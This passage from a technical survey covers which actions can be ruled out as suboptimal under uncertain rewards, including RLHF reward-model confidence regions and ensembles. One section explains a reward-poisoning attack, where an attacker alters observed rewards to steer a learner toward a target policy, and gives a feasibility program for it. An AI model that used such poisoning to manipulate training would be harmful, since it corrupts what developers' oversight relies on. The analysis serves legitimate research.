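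Uncertainty can also grow in ways other than a box. In the four-action example, suppose we start out certain of $r_1$, with a weight of 0 on $r_2$, and then gradually widen the range of weights. At first A is best and the other three actions are excluded. B becomes possibly optimal when the range reaches about 0.43, and D does when it reaches 0.75. C stays excluded even when the range covers every weight.

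Actions do not always become possibly optimal in order of gap size. Under $r_1$, the gaps are 0.3 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.6 for D. In a box around $r_1$, each radius is half the gap, so C becomes possibly optimal before D. With mixtures, D becomes possibly optimal and C never does, because moving towards $r_2$ closes D's gap but leaves C exactly 0.2 behind B. A large gap therefore guarantees a large radius only in a box, and an action with a smaller gap can stay excluded throughout if no plausible error would close that gap.

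### When every exclusion disappears

When the plausible rewards form a box, every exclusion eventually fails as the allowed error grows, because the box comes to contain a degenerate reward, under which all actions are optimal in every state. A linear program finds the error at which this happens.

If all actions are optimal in every state, each one's $Q$ value equals the value of its state. Putting equal values into the formula that recovers a reward from a $Q$ table gives

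$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s').$$

Any choice of the numbers $V(s)$ produces a degenerate reward, and every degenerate reward has this form. These are also exactly the rewards that potential shaping can produce from a reward of zero. To find the one closest to $\hat r$, we solve

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{V,\,\varepsilon}\quad & \varepsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad & -\varepsilon\ \le\ \hat r(s,a)-V(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\ \le\ \varepsilon\quad\text{for all } s,a.
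\end{aligned}$$

The program has one variable per state plus $\varepsilon$, and two constraints per state-action pair, so it remains practical when the mixed-integer program is too slow. For the three responses, it gives 0.075, the value of $\varepsilon$ at which all three scores can equal 0.525.

The smallest error at which a single reward makes every action optimal in every state is an upper bound on every critical radius. Some or all of the exclusions may disappear at a much smaller error, because different rewards can make different actions optimal. In the task with states A and B, both exclusions are gone at an error of 0.05. A single reward that makes all four state-action pairs optimal must give moving and staying the same average reward across the two states, and the box contains no such reward until the error reaches 0.5.

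If all the estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the task never ends, no exclusion can have a radius above 0.5. A constant reward of 0.5 is within 0.5 of every estimate, and every policy earns the same total under it, $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, so no action is ruled out. The exclusion of neglecting the machine has a radius of exactly 0.5, the largest possible on that scale.

The limit of one half does not apply to tasks that can end. Suppose running a machine earns 1 per step, and scrapping it earns 0 and ends the task. If both actions earned 0.5 instead, running the machine would still be better, with a discounted total of 5 against 0.5 for scrapping it. An error of $\varepsilon$ can raise the reward for scrapping to $\varepsilon$ and lower the reward for running to $1-\varepsilon$. Scrapping is then optimal if $\varepsilon$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)/0.1$, the value of running the machine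 forever, so the exclusion's radius is $10/11$, or about 0.91. An error of 1 is always enough to undo an exclusion, because the box then contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every action is optimal.

In tasks that never end, the collapse still happens if the true reward is also known to lie between 0 and 1, because a constant reward of 0.5 meets that condition. An exclusion can survive any amount of error only if the form of the reward is restricted, as it is for C, where the reward must be a mixture of $r_1$ and $r_2$.

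## Which exclusions survive when the reward is almost unknown

Even if we have no feedback and know only the form of the reward function, a restriction on that form can still rule out some actions. The function might assign a separate number to every action in every state, assign a number to each state, or add up a few weighted features.

### A separate reward for every action

If each state-action pair can have any reward, no exclusion survives. For any deterministic policy, we can give a reward of 0 to the actions it chooses and $-1$ to all others. The policy then earns 0, the highest possible return, and every other action has a gap of exactly 1. So every action is the only optimal one in its state under some reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward and every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some reward.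 Knowing the range of the rewards doesn't help. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward changes no comparisons between policies, so the result still holds if all rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

Knowing $V^*$ exactly in every state would not rule out any action. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, proves that for any list of state values, exactly one degenerate reward, under which every action is optimal, has those optimal values. If we pick one action in each state and subtract a small penalty from this reward for the others, the optimal values stay the same and the chosen actions become the only optimal ones.

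When immediate rewards are unknown, they can cancel any difference in value between the next states. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because moves have no reward of their own. Only the next position matters, so a program that knows the value of every position can easily choose a good move.

Rewards can also depend on the next state, as $r(s,a,s')$. This does not change which actions are ruled out, because expected return depends only on the average of $r(s,a,s')$ over next states, which is an ordinary reward $r(s,a)$.

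### Rewards that depend only on the state

The result changes if the reward depends only on the state. Suppose an agent can go to X, go to Y, or toss a coin to decide between them, and it can never leave either place. If X gives a reward of $x$ per step and Y gives $y$, the coin toss is worth the average of the other two actions, so it is worse than the better one unless $x=y$, when all three tie. Under the previous class of rewards, a bonus for tossing the coin could make it the best action, but a reward that depends only on the state can't include such a bonus.

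The coin toss is no longer ruled out if it has even a small chance of leading to a state that no other action can reach. Suppose it leads to a third permanent state, Z, 1% of the time. If Z gives a reward of 1 per step and X and Y give 0, tossing the coin is the only action with any chance of a reward.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies this class of rewards using *visit distributions*, which list how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. A visit distribution is non-dominated if some reward makes it strictly better than all others at some discount factor. The paper shows that if such a reward exists at one discount factor between 0 and 1, one exists at all of them. For rewards on states, then, the transitions determine which actions can be strictly best, regardless of how heavily the agent discounts the future.

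A policy can be dominated even if each of its actions is sometimes strictly best. In the earlier task with states A and B, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state. It should stay in the state with the higher reward and move there from the other one. The policy that always moves is therefore never strictly best. But in each state, both staying and moving are strictly best under some rewards, so neither action is excluded.

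Strictly speaking, the coin toss isn't excluded either, because it is optimal when $x=y$. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that such ties have probability zero if the rewards are drawn from a continuous distribution. (Two actions that lead to the same next states with the same probabilities always tie, but swapping one for the other doesn't change a policy's visit distribution.) So whether the coin toss counts as excluded depends on whether we consider exact indifference between X and Y plausible.

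### Rewards built from a few features

Designers often describe each action by a list of features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(a)=w\cdot\phi(a)$. Suppose four actions have two features each, with values $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(0,0)$. Their rewards are $w_1$, $w_2$, $-w_1-w_2$ and 0.

The action at $(0,0)$ always has reward zero. The rewards of the other three actions add up to zero, so at least one of them is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when both weights are zero. For every other pair of weights, the action at $(0,0)$ is therefore worse than one of the others, so we can exclude it however little we know about the weights. Each of the other three actions is strictly best for some weights, such as $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ respectively.

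If we plot the features as points, the first three actions form a triangle and the fourth lies strictly inside it. An action strictly inside the convex hull of the others is suboptimal for every non-zero weight vector, because in any direction some other action lies further out. For weights of length 1, the action's smallest gap is its distance from the nearest side of the hull. Here that distance is $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, and the gap reaches it when the weights are proportional to $(1,-2)$.

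"Strictly inside" matters when the features are redundant. If the features of every action add up to 1, the hull is flat, and equal weights give every action the same reward. We therefore have to remove equal weights from the set, as well as zero weights, before we can exclude any action.

The same reasoning applies when further decisions follow, but we replace an action's features with the expected discounted total of each feature over a whole plan. An action is then excluded for all non-zero weights if every plan that starts with it has totals strictly inside the convex hull of all plans' totals.

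The theorem about rival plans can't justify an exclusion of this kind, because the set of non-zero weights is not convex. The average of $w$ and $-w$ is zero, which is outside the set. If another action has a higher reward than $(0,0)$ under $w$, its reward is lower by the same amount under $-w$, so no alternative, randomised or not, is better under all the weights. The action $(0,0)$ is also the only one of the four whose reward never falls below zero.

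Knowing the signs of the weights helps in two ways. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, measured against a typical answer, and everyone agrees that neither is ever harmful. The weights are then non-negative, and unless both are zero, at least one of $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ has a positive reward. This excludes $(-1,-1)$ as well as $(0,0)$. It also makes the set of possible weights convex once we scale them to add up to 1, so a rival now exists. One rival is a fair coin toss between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which has an expected reward of 0.5 whatever the weights. It beats $(0,0)$ by 0.5 and $(-1,-1)$ by 1.5.

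Both signs are needed. If we know only that the first weight is positive, $(-1,-1)$ is still best for weights of 1 and $-3$.

Exclusions become rarer as we add features, because with $d$ features it takes at least $d+1$ actions to surround another one. Suppose we draw the features of ten actions independently from a continuous distribution that is symmetric around the features of an eleventh. By a formula that J. G. Wendel published in 1962, the ten surround the eleventh with a probability of 98% if there are two features, 50% if there are five and 2% if there are eight. In the extreme case, we give every action its own reward, which amounts to giving it its own feature, and then no action can lie inside the hull of the others.

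### A convex program for whole policies

Research on reward poisoning has recently produced a related test for multi-step tasks. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study linear decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in $d$ known features. The task has a fixed number of steps, and the reward weights at step $h$ are $\theta_h$. An attacker wants a learner to follow a target policy $\pi^\dagger$ and can alter the rewards that the learner sees. The following program looks for altered weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that would achieve this:

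$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\quad & \epsilon\\
\text{subject to}\quad & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ge \epsilon+Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a)\quad\text{for every other action } a,\\
& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h^\dagger=\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta_h,\\
& \|\theta_h^\dagger\|\le\sqrt d.
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint requires the target action to be better than every alternative by at least $\epsilon$, and the second leaves the rewards of the target policy's actions unchanged. Both apply at every step, in each state that the target policy reaches with positive probability. The third constraint limits the size of the weights.

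The program is convex, so standard software can solve it efficiently. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the attack can succeed at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes if and only if the maximum of $\epsilon$ is positive. The second constraint keeps this cost low because it ensures that a learner following the target policy sees the true rewards. The attacker therefore alters rewards only when the learner departs from that policy, which happens less and less often.

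If the maximum is zero or negative, the paper calls the process intrinsically robust for that target. The test for this differs from an exclusion test in several ways, although the result sounds like a permanent exclusion. We can illustrate the differences with one-step examples, leaving aside the paper's limits on the size of features and rewards.

When the target is $(0,0)$, the maximum is zero, reached when the weights are zero. The paper counts this as robust because the attacker needs a strict advantage. In an exclusion test, the same tie means the action could be optimal, unless we have removed the zero weights from the set.

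With $(1,0)$ as the target and a true first weight of $-0.1$, the second constraint fixes the target's reward at $-0.1$. This is lower than the reward of $(0,0)$ whatever the second weight is, and the maximum is $-0.15$. But if every weight vector is plausible, $(1,0)$ is not excluded, because it is the best action when the weights are $(1,0)$. So a policy can be impossible to impose with little change to the rewards even though each of its actions is possibly optimal.

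The program can also fail to exclude a response that every plausible reward function rules out. For the three responses that scored 0.60, 0.58 and 0.45, each with its own feature, the program must keep C's score at 0.45, but it can make C best by lowering A's score by more than 0.15 and B's by more than 0.13. C's critical radius is only 0.075 because an error can also raise C's score. If the error is at most 0.05, C remains excluded, but the program gives a positive maximum because its third constraint allows rewards that are not plausible. The paper notes that a limit on the change to each reward can replace this constraint, which brings the program closer to an exclusion test.

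To turn Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' program into a full exclusion test for an action $a$ in a state $s$, we would drop the second constraint, replace the third with the reward uncertainty set and accept a maximum of zero as a success. We would also have to consider every policy that takes $a$ in $s$. Their extension to sets of target policies works only if all the policies visit the same states. Otherwise the program has to be solved separately for each policy, and there may be far too many policies for that.

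### More reward parameters, more optimal policies

An experiment by Regan and Boutilier shows how quickly the number of nondominated policies can grow with the number of reward parameters. They generated random decision processes with 64 states, each described by six yes-or-no attributes. The reward was a sum of contributions from one to four of these attributes, with two parameters per attribute, one for yes and one for no. Each parameter could take any value in a randomly generated interval. They used piWitness to find every nondominated policy. The table gives the results for 20 problems of each kind.

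| Reward parameters | Mean number of nondominated policies | Standard deviation | Mean run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 0.89 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 10.05 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 759.6 | 707.4 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 22 hours |

We would expect a mean of about 2 in the first row because, in a task that never ends, only the difference between the two parameters affects which policy is best. One policy is optimal if the difference is positive and another if it is negative. This argument allows at most two policies, so the slight excess over 2 may come from rounding in the search. Going from two parameters to eight multiplied the mean by about 3,000.

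The number of states had a much weaker effect. With a reward based on two attributes, going from 4 states to 64 raised the mean number of nondominated policies from 3.5 to 11.3, and the run time from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds. Regan and Boutilier say the difference arises because a reward with more parameters can vary more across states and actions, so different policies become optimal. When they gave every state-action pair its own interval, some problems with only 3 to 7 states and five actions had more than 1,000 nondominated policies.

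These policy counts are only indirect evidence about excluded actions. If 13 of the 64 states have two possibly optimal actions each and the rest have one, the choices can combine into as many as 8,192 policies, which is more than the mean in the last row. But with five actions, five policies are enough to remove every exclusion if no two take the same action in any state. Small counts are more informative. When there are five actions and only two nondominated policies, most actions are excluded, because at most two per state can be possibly optimal, apart from ties.

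Regan and Boutilier placed the intervals around a randomly chosen true reward, so their results describe partial knowledge of the reward. An action that no policy took in these problems might become possibly optimal if the intervals were wider.

### Demonstrations and degenerate rewards

So far we have assumed no data. Demonstrations add surprisingly little on their own when every state-action pair can have its own reward. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, use a formula from earlier work by Metelli and others for all the rewards that make a demonstrator optimal:

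$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V(s')-\zeta(s,a).$$

$V(s)$ is the optimal value under the resulting reward and can be any number. $\zeta(s,a)$ is the action gap, which must be zero for actions that the demonstrator takes and can be zero or positive for the others. Setting every gap to zero gives a degenerate reward that makes every action optimal, so demonstrations alone exclude nothing, even with unlimited data and a demonstrator known to be optimal.

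Lindner and colleagues show that if we instead require every gap to be strictly positive, the demonstrator's policy becomes the only optimal one. Every action the demonstrator didn't take is then excluded. So the same demonstrations can exclude nothing or everything the demonstrator avoided, depending on what we assume about ties. Requiring a minimum gap, or *margin*, for untaken actions has the same effect, and its exclusions are correct only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action.

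Normalising the rewards can rule out the zero reward, but whether it also rules out other degenerate rewards depends on the normalisation. Kim and colleagues require all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1, which removes the zero reward but keeps the constant reward $1/(|S||A|)$. Requiring at least one action gap to equal 1 would remove every degenerate reward. Even then, if the demonstrator avoided two or more actions, we couldn't exclude any particular one, since any one of them could have a gap of zero while another has a gap of 1.

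Normalisation is more useful when the reward has only a few features, because the gaps then cannot vary independently. Suppose the features of ten actions form the corners of a ten-sided convex shape, and a demonstrator picks one of them. Under any non-zero weights that make this action optimal, only its two neighbours can tie with it, so the other seven are excluded. In the triangle example, both of the other corners are neighbours, so a demonstration of $(1,0)$ excludes only $(0,0)$, which was already excluded.

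Information about the quality of demonstrators can shrink the set of plausible rewards without excluding any action. Poiani and colleagues add imperfect demonstrators known to fall short of the optimum by at most $\xi$. In one of their examples, the optimal demonstrator takes action $A_1$ and the imperfect one takes $A_2$. The first choice implies that the reward of $A_1$ is at least as high as that of $A_2$, and the limit on the imperfect demonstrator implies that the difference is at most $\xi$. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\xi=0.1$, the second condition cuts the plausible pairs from half of the square of possible rewards to less than a tenth of it. But $A_2$ could still be optimal, because the two rewards could be equal. Excluding an action requires a lower limit above zero on how far it falls short of the best action, and a limit on a demonstrator's loss provides only an upper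 limit.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines the set of rewards under which a demonstrator's loss compared with the optimum lies between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$. If $L$ is positive, the set can't contain a degenerate reward, since nobody loses anything under one. In a one-step problem, if a demonstrator always takes the same action and is known to lose at least $L$, we can rule out that action. In longer tasks, we learn only that the demonstrator makes a mistake somewhere, and the set may not show where.

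Kim and colleagues suggest two other constraints. One requires some slack in the Bellman inequalities for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited, to discourage rewards that make those actions look optimal. This assumes that actions nobody tried are worse. The other uses known differences in performance between demonstrators. If one demonstrator is better than another, the reward can't be constant, because a constant reward would give both the same return. In a one-step problem where each demonstrator always takes a single action, this constraint also excludes the worse demonstrator's action. In both cases, the exclusions come from information or assumptions beyond the demonstrations.

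### States the demonstrator never visited

A demonstrator who always starts in the same place and behaves well may never reach many states. Earlier definitions of the set of plausible rewards required the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, which we can check only if we know what the demonstrator would do everywhere. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, instead require only that the demonstrator achieve the highest possible return from the starting point. They prove that the demonstrations then do not constrain which action is optimal in states the demonstrator never reaches.

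Any action in a state the demonstrator never visited can be the only optimal one there, even if the demonstrator was uniquely optimal in every state it visited. Suppose the reward is 0 for the demonstrator's actions in visited states, for action $a$ in one unvisited state, and for one arbitrary action in each other unvisited state, and $-1$ for everything else. No policy can earn more than 0, so the demonstrator is still optimal, and $a$ beats every alternative in its state by 1. The demonstrations do limit how valuable an unvisited state can be if the demonstrator could have gone there, but they don't rank the actions within it. Requiring the demonstrator's actions to beat the untaken ones by some margin in visited states doesn't change this.

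We may also not know where untried actions lead. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli therefore define two sets of rewards. The smaller contains the rewards that make the demonstrator optimal under every transition model that fits the data, and the larger contains those that do so under at least one. The set for the true transitions lies between them. Their algorithm, PIRLO, also allows for sampling error, so the true set still lies between its two estimated sets with high probability.

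The larger set is safer for exclusions, as with the outer bounds described earlier. The transitions also affect the action gap directly, because they determine which future rewards follow an action. To avoid false exclusions, we should therefore exclude an action only if it is suboptimal for every pairing of a reward in the larger set with a transition model that makes that reward plausible.

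## Exclusions from reward models trained on human feedback

Demonstrations seldom rule out an action without further assumptions. Comparisons between responses are more informative, but some uncertainty remains. Developers can describe it with a confidence region or an ensemble of reward models. Exclusions based on a confidence region come with a guarantee, whereas nearly every exclusion based on a small ensemble arises because the ensemble has so few models.

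### Coverage

Suppose a method produces confidence regions that contain, or *cover*, the true reward with probability 95%. Every excluded action is suboptimal under every reward in the region, so when the region covers the true reward, every excluded action is suboptimal under the true reward too. The probability that every exclusion is correct is therefore at least 95%.

This guarantee applies to all prompts at once, including prompts that nobody has written yet. It also holds if someone picks out the most surprising exclusions, so readers don't need to correct for the number of actions tested. In up to 5% of datasets, the region misses the true reward. Many exclusions may then be wrong at the same time, or they may all still be right, if the true reward lies just outside the region and the same actions are best there. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that 95% of the exclusions are correct.

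The guarantee requires the true reward to belong to the class of rewards under consideration. Suppose people care about accuracy, no feature measures it, and confident answers in the data are more often accurate. The fitted reward will then favour a confident tone. More comparisons of the same kind shrink the region of plausible rewards around this wrong one, which makes false exclusions more likely.

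### Two tests for a linear reward

In the one-step case with a linear reward, $r_\theta(a)=\theta\cdot\phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ lists the features of response $a$ to a given prompt. For a language model, Zhu and colleagues suggest taking the features from the network with its last layer removed. Their confidence region, introduced earlier, is an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\theta$. Here we write the part of its constant that depends on the size of the rewards separately, as $\kappa$:

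$$\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Sigma\le\beta,\qquad \beta=C\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\|u\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}$, $d$ is the number of features and $1-\delta$ is the coverage. $\Sigma$ is the average of $vv^\top$ over the comparisons, with $v$ the difference between the features of the two responses. We assume here that the comparisons cover every direction, so that $\Sigma$ has an inverse. $C$ is a constant that Zhu and colleagues leave unspecified.

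The factor $\kappa$ equals $2+e^{LB}+e^{-LB}$, where $L$ is the maximum length of the feature vectors and $B$ is the maximum length of $\theta$. It is about 5 when $LB=1$ and about 150 when $LB=5$. It grows with $LB$ because people almost always choose the better response when the two are very unequal, so their choices give little information about the size of the difference.

To test response $a$ exactly, we look for the closest weights to $\hat\theta$ that make it best:

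$$\min_\theta\ \|\hat\theta-\theta\|_\Sigma\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\cdot\big(\phi(a)-\phi(b)\big)\ge0\ \text{ for every other response } b.$$

The region excludes $a$ exactly when this minimum is larger than $\beta$. The minimization is a convex quadratic program with one constraint per rival, and its minimum corresponds to the critical radius for an ellipsoid.

A simpler test uses a single rival $b$. Write $v=\phi(b)-\phi(a)$. The estimated lead of $b$ is $\hat\theta\cdot v$, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its error is at most $\beta\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ for any weights in the region. So the region excludes $a$ if

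$$\hat\theta\cdot v>\beta\,\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Every action this test excludes is ruled out across the whole region, but the test can miss other actions that are also ruled out. Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, $\hat\theta=(1,0)$ and $a$ has features $(0,0)$, with two rivals at $(1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$. Each rival leads $a$ by 1, but each difference in features has length $\sqrt5$, so the simple test excludes $a$ only if $\beta$ is below 0.45. The closest weights that make $a$ best are $(0,0)$, at a distance of 1, so the exact test excludes $a$ whenever $\beta$ is below 1. The tests differ because the simple test considers each rival separately. A fair coin toss between the rivals has average features $(1,0)$, so it still leads $a$ by 1, but its lead doesn't depend on the second weight. By the earlier theorem about rival plans, the simple test becomes exact if we allow randomised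 rivals.

Both tests use the uncertainty in the difference between two rewards, which can be much smaller than the uncertainty in either reward. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so comparing them repeatedly provides information about only the second weight. The reward of each response stays as uncertain as the prior limits on the weights allow, even when people have made it clear which response is better. Checking whether the intervals for the two rewards overlap would then fail to exclude the worse response, even though the comparisons support excluding it.

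*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) instead defines the region by likelihood. The region contains every reward whose log-likelihood, which measures how well the reward explains the recorded choices, is within a chosen margin of the maximum. To test whether the region excludes $a$, we can fit the reward twice, once freely and once with the constraint that $a$ is best. The region excludes $a$ if the constraint lowers the log-likelihood by more than the margin. For a linear reward, both fits are convex problems.

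A response is hard to exclude if it is unfamiliar, meaning that it differs from the alternatives in a direction that few comparisons covered. The error in the estimated lead can then be large, which leaves the response possibly optimal even if its score is low. Zhu and colleagues recommend a *pessimistic* policy, which applies maximin to the region and measures rewards relative to a reference response. This policy avoids unfamiliar responses because their worst cases are poor, but a response it does not choose may still be the best one.

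### How many comparisons an exclusion takes

Suppose $b$ is truly better than $a$ by $g$. If the region covers the true reward, the estimated lead is at least $g-\beta\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. The simple test therefore excludes $a$ as soon as $g>2\beta\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$. Substituting the formula for $\beta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n>\frac{4C^2\kappa^2\,\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{g^2}.$$

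Halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The number of features $d$ affects this number directly and can also affect it through $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2$. If the compared responses differ by vectors of length 1 spread evenly over all directions, then $\Sigma=I/d$, and a difference $v$ of length 1 has $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}^2=d$. The number of comparisons needed then grows as $\kappa^2d^2/g^2$. One factor of $d$ comes from the size of the region and the other from dividing the data among $d$ directions.

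Jia finds the same growth for a related problem. His algorithm chooses which responses to compare as it learns, and it finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after about $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. He also proves that every algorithm has a total loss at least proportional to $d\sqrt K$ over $K$ rounds on some problems, so the factor $d^2$ is unavoidable in general. This lower bound does not include $\kappa^2$, so whether that factor is also unavoidable remains open. If every token has its own reward weights, the number of comparisons in his bound also grows with the cube of the response length.

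We can estimate the growth by replacing the unspecified constant with a large-sample approximation. When most choices are close to 50–50, the region with 95% coverage has a squared radius of $4\chi^2_d/n$, where $\chi^2_d$ is the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For evenly spread data, the condition becomes $n>16\,d\,\chi^2_d/g^2$.

| Number of features | Comparisons for a gap of 0.5 | Comparisons for a gap of 0.1 |
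|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 290,000 |
| 100 | 800,000 | 20 million |
| 1,000 | 69 million | 1.7 billion |

A gap of 0.5 means that people prefer $b$ about 62% of the time. If the estimated lead equals the true one, a quarter of these comparisons are enough. The totals may also be too high for language models because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually vary in far fewer directions than the network has features. Having people rank several responses at once also helps because, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking gives a more precise estimate than splitting it into pairs, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

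Many of the comparisons are needed only because the ellipsoid covers every prompt at once. If we only want exclusions for one prompt with 1,000 responses chosen in advance, we can test each rival's lead separately. The best response has 999 rivals, so allowing an error probability of $0.05/999$ for each keeps the total risk of wrongly excluding it below 5%. In the same large-sample approximation, a rival's lead must then exceed 3.9 standard errors to exclude a response, compared with 11.2 for the ellipsoid with 100 features. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this threshold, so the separate tests need about an eighth as many.

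Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive large-sample confidence intervals that could be used for such tests, and test whether two responses to the same question have equal rewards. To account for variation among the people comparing responses, their model multiplies the difference in reward between two responses by a number that depends on the person's characteristics, such as expertise. If the difference is 1, someone with a multiplier of 2 prefers the better response 88% of the time, and someone with a multiplier of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A negative multiplier describes someone who tends to prefer the worse response.

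If a reward model assumes that all raters are equally reliable when they are not, its region may have less than the stated coverage. But the model of Liu and colleagues still assumes one true reward that all raters share, so it can represent a careless rater but not one with different values. The multiplier must also be a linear function of known features of the rater. Part of that function must have a known coefficient, because otherwise doubling every multiplier and halving every reward would predict the same choices.

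### Ensembles as draws from a posterior

Large reward models rarely come with a usable confidence region, so developers often train an ensemble of models and compare their scores. Ideally, the models are independent draws from a posterior, the probability distribution over rewards given the data. The probability that a model scores a given response highest then equals the posterior probability that the response is best.

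The risk of a false exclusion is then the same as with randomly sampled rewards. If a response is best with probability $p$, the probability that none of the $K$ members ranks it best is $(1-p)^K$.

| Probability that the response is best | Chance that five members exclude it | Members needed to bring this chance to 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 299 |

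For small probabilities, the number of members needed is about $3/p$.

The true reward counts as one more draw from the same posterior, so we can also calculate how often an ensemble excludes the response that is truly best. If response $a$ is best with probability $p_a$, this happens with probability

$$\sum_a p_a(1-p_a)^K.$$

If ten responses are equally likely to be best, an ensemble of five reward models will exclude the best one 59% of the time. If one response has a 0.9 probability of being best, the ensemble will exclude the best one at most about 10% of the time. A small ensemble's exclusions are therefore most reliable when the data already point to one response.

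The number of exclusions is not evidence of reliability. Without ties, each reward model in an ensemble scores one response highest, so five models exclude at least 995 of 1,000 responses, however accurate the models are. If all 1,000 were equally likely to be best, the best one would be excluded at least 99.5% of the time. Many of the excluded responses may also be nearly as good as those scored highest.

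### Members with different scales

As explained earlier, mixtures keep compromise responses and make exclusions independent of each member's scale. But reward models can differ in more than scale. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that each Bradley-Terry reward model can add its own constant to all scores for a prompt, which makes the minimum or median across models meaningless. They add a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

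Exclusion under mixtures needs no such correction. Suppose we replace each member $r_k$ by $c_kr_k+m_k$, where $c_k$ is positive and $m_k$ is the same for every response to the prompt. If the weights $w_k$ made response $a$ best before, weights proportional to $w_k/c_k$ make it best now. The constants $m_k$ cancel in every comparison between responses, and the factors $c_k$ cancel against the new weights:

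$$\sum_k\frac{w_k}{c_k}\big[c_kr_k(a)-c_kr_k(b)\big]=\sum_kw_k\big[r_k(a)-r_k(b)\big]\ge0.$$

Rescaling one reward model can change which choice has the highest average reward, as in the four-action example, and adding a constant to one model's scores can change which choice has the highest minimum. Suppose one model gives responses X and Y scores of 1.0 and 0.4, and a second gives them 0.2 and 0.6. Y has the higher minimum, but X does if we add 1 to both of the second model's scores. Comparing the responses under every mixture of the two models rules out neither, with or without the added constant.

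### Ways of combining an ensemble

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimization, in which a language model's score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. The researchers used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on its judgements for 46,000 prompts. Some experiments reversed 25% of the judgements to imitate disagreement between people. The five members of each ensemble had the same training data and started from the same language model, differing only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data.

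One study compared three ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance across members from the mean. When a language model generated up to 12,500 answers and returned the one with the highest combined score, the last two rules showed no overoptimization, even with reversed judgements. All three rules improved the final quality compared with single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean judgements and about 75% with reversed ones. When the reward models were used to train the language model, the last two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

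Performance improved noticeably from three ensemble members to four but little from four to five. A few members can estimate an average score well, but exclusions need many more, because detecting a response with a 1% chance of being best takes hundreds.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, by Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), shows that all three rules follow from one formula,

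$$-\tau\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^Ke^{-r_k(a)/\tau}\Big).$$

As $\tau$ becomes large, this approaches the mean score, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. Keeping only the mean and variance of the scores gives the variance rule with $\lambda=1/(2\tau)$, which is exact when the scores are normally distributed.

The variance rule can choose a response that every member agrees is worse. Suppose all five members give X a score of 1, while four give Y a score of 1.1 and the fifth gives it 6.1. Y is better under every member and every mixture, so the ensemble excludes X. But Y's scores have a mean of 2.1 and a variance of 4. With $\lambda=0.5$, a value that Coste and colleagues used, the variance rule gives Y a score of 0.1 and picks X. The full formula with $\tau=1$ gives Y a score of 1.32 and picks Y. The variance rule fails here because, as Hahami and colleagues observe,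 its score can fall below the lowest member's score, which no distribution over the members can justify.

The variance estimate is also uncertain. With five members, Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at about 71%, assuming normally distributed scores. By their formula, reducing the error to 10% would take 201 members. So we can't reliably use the spread of five scores to set a confidence region and exclude responses.

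### How often reward models agree on the best response

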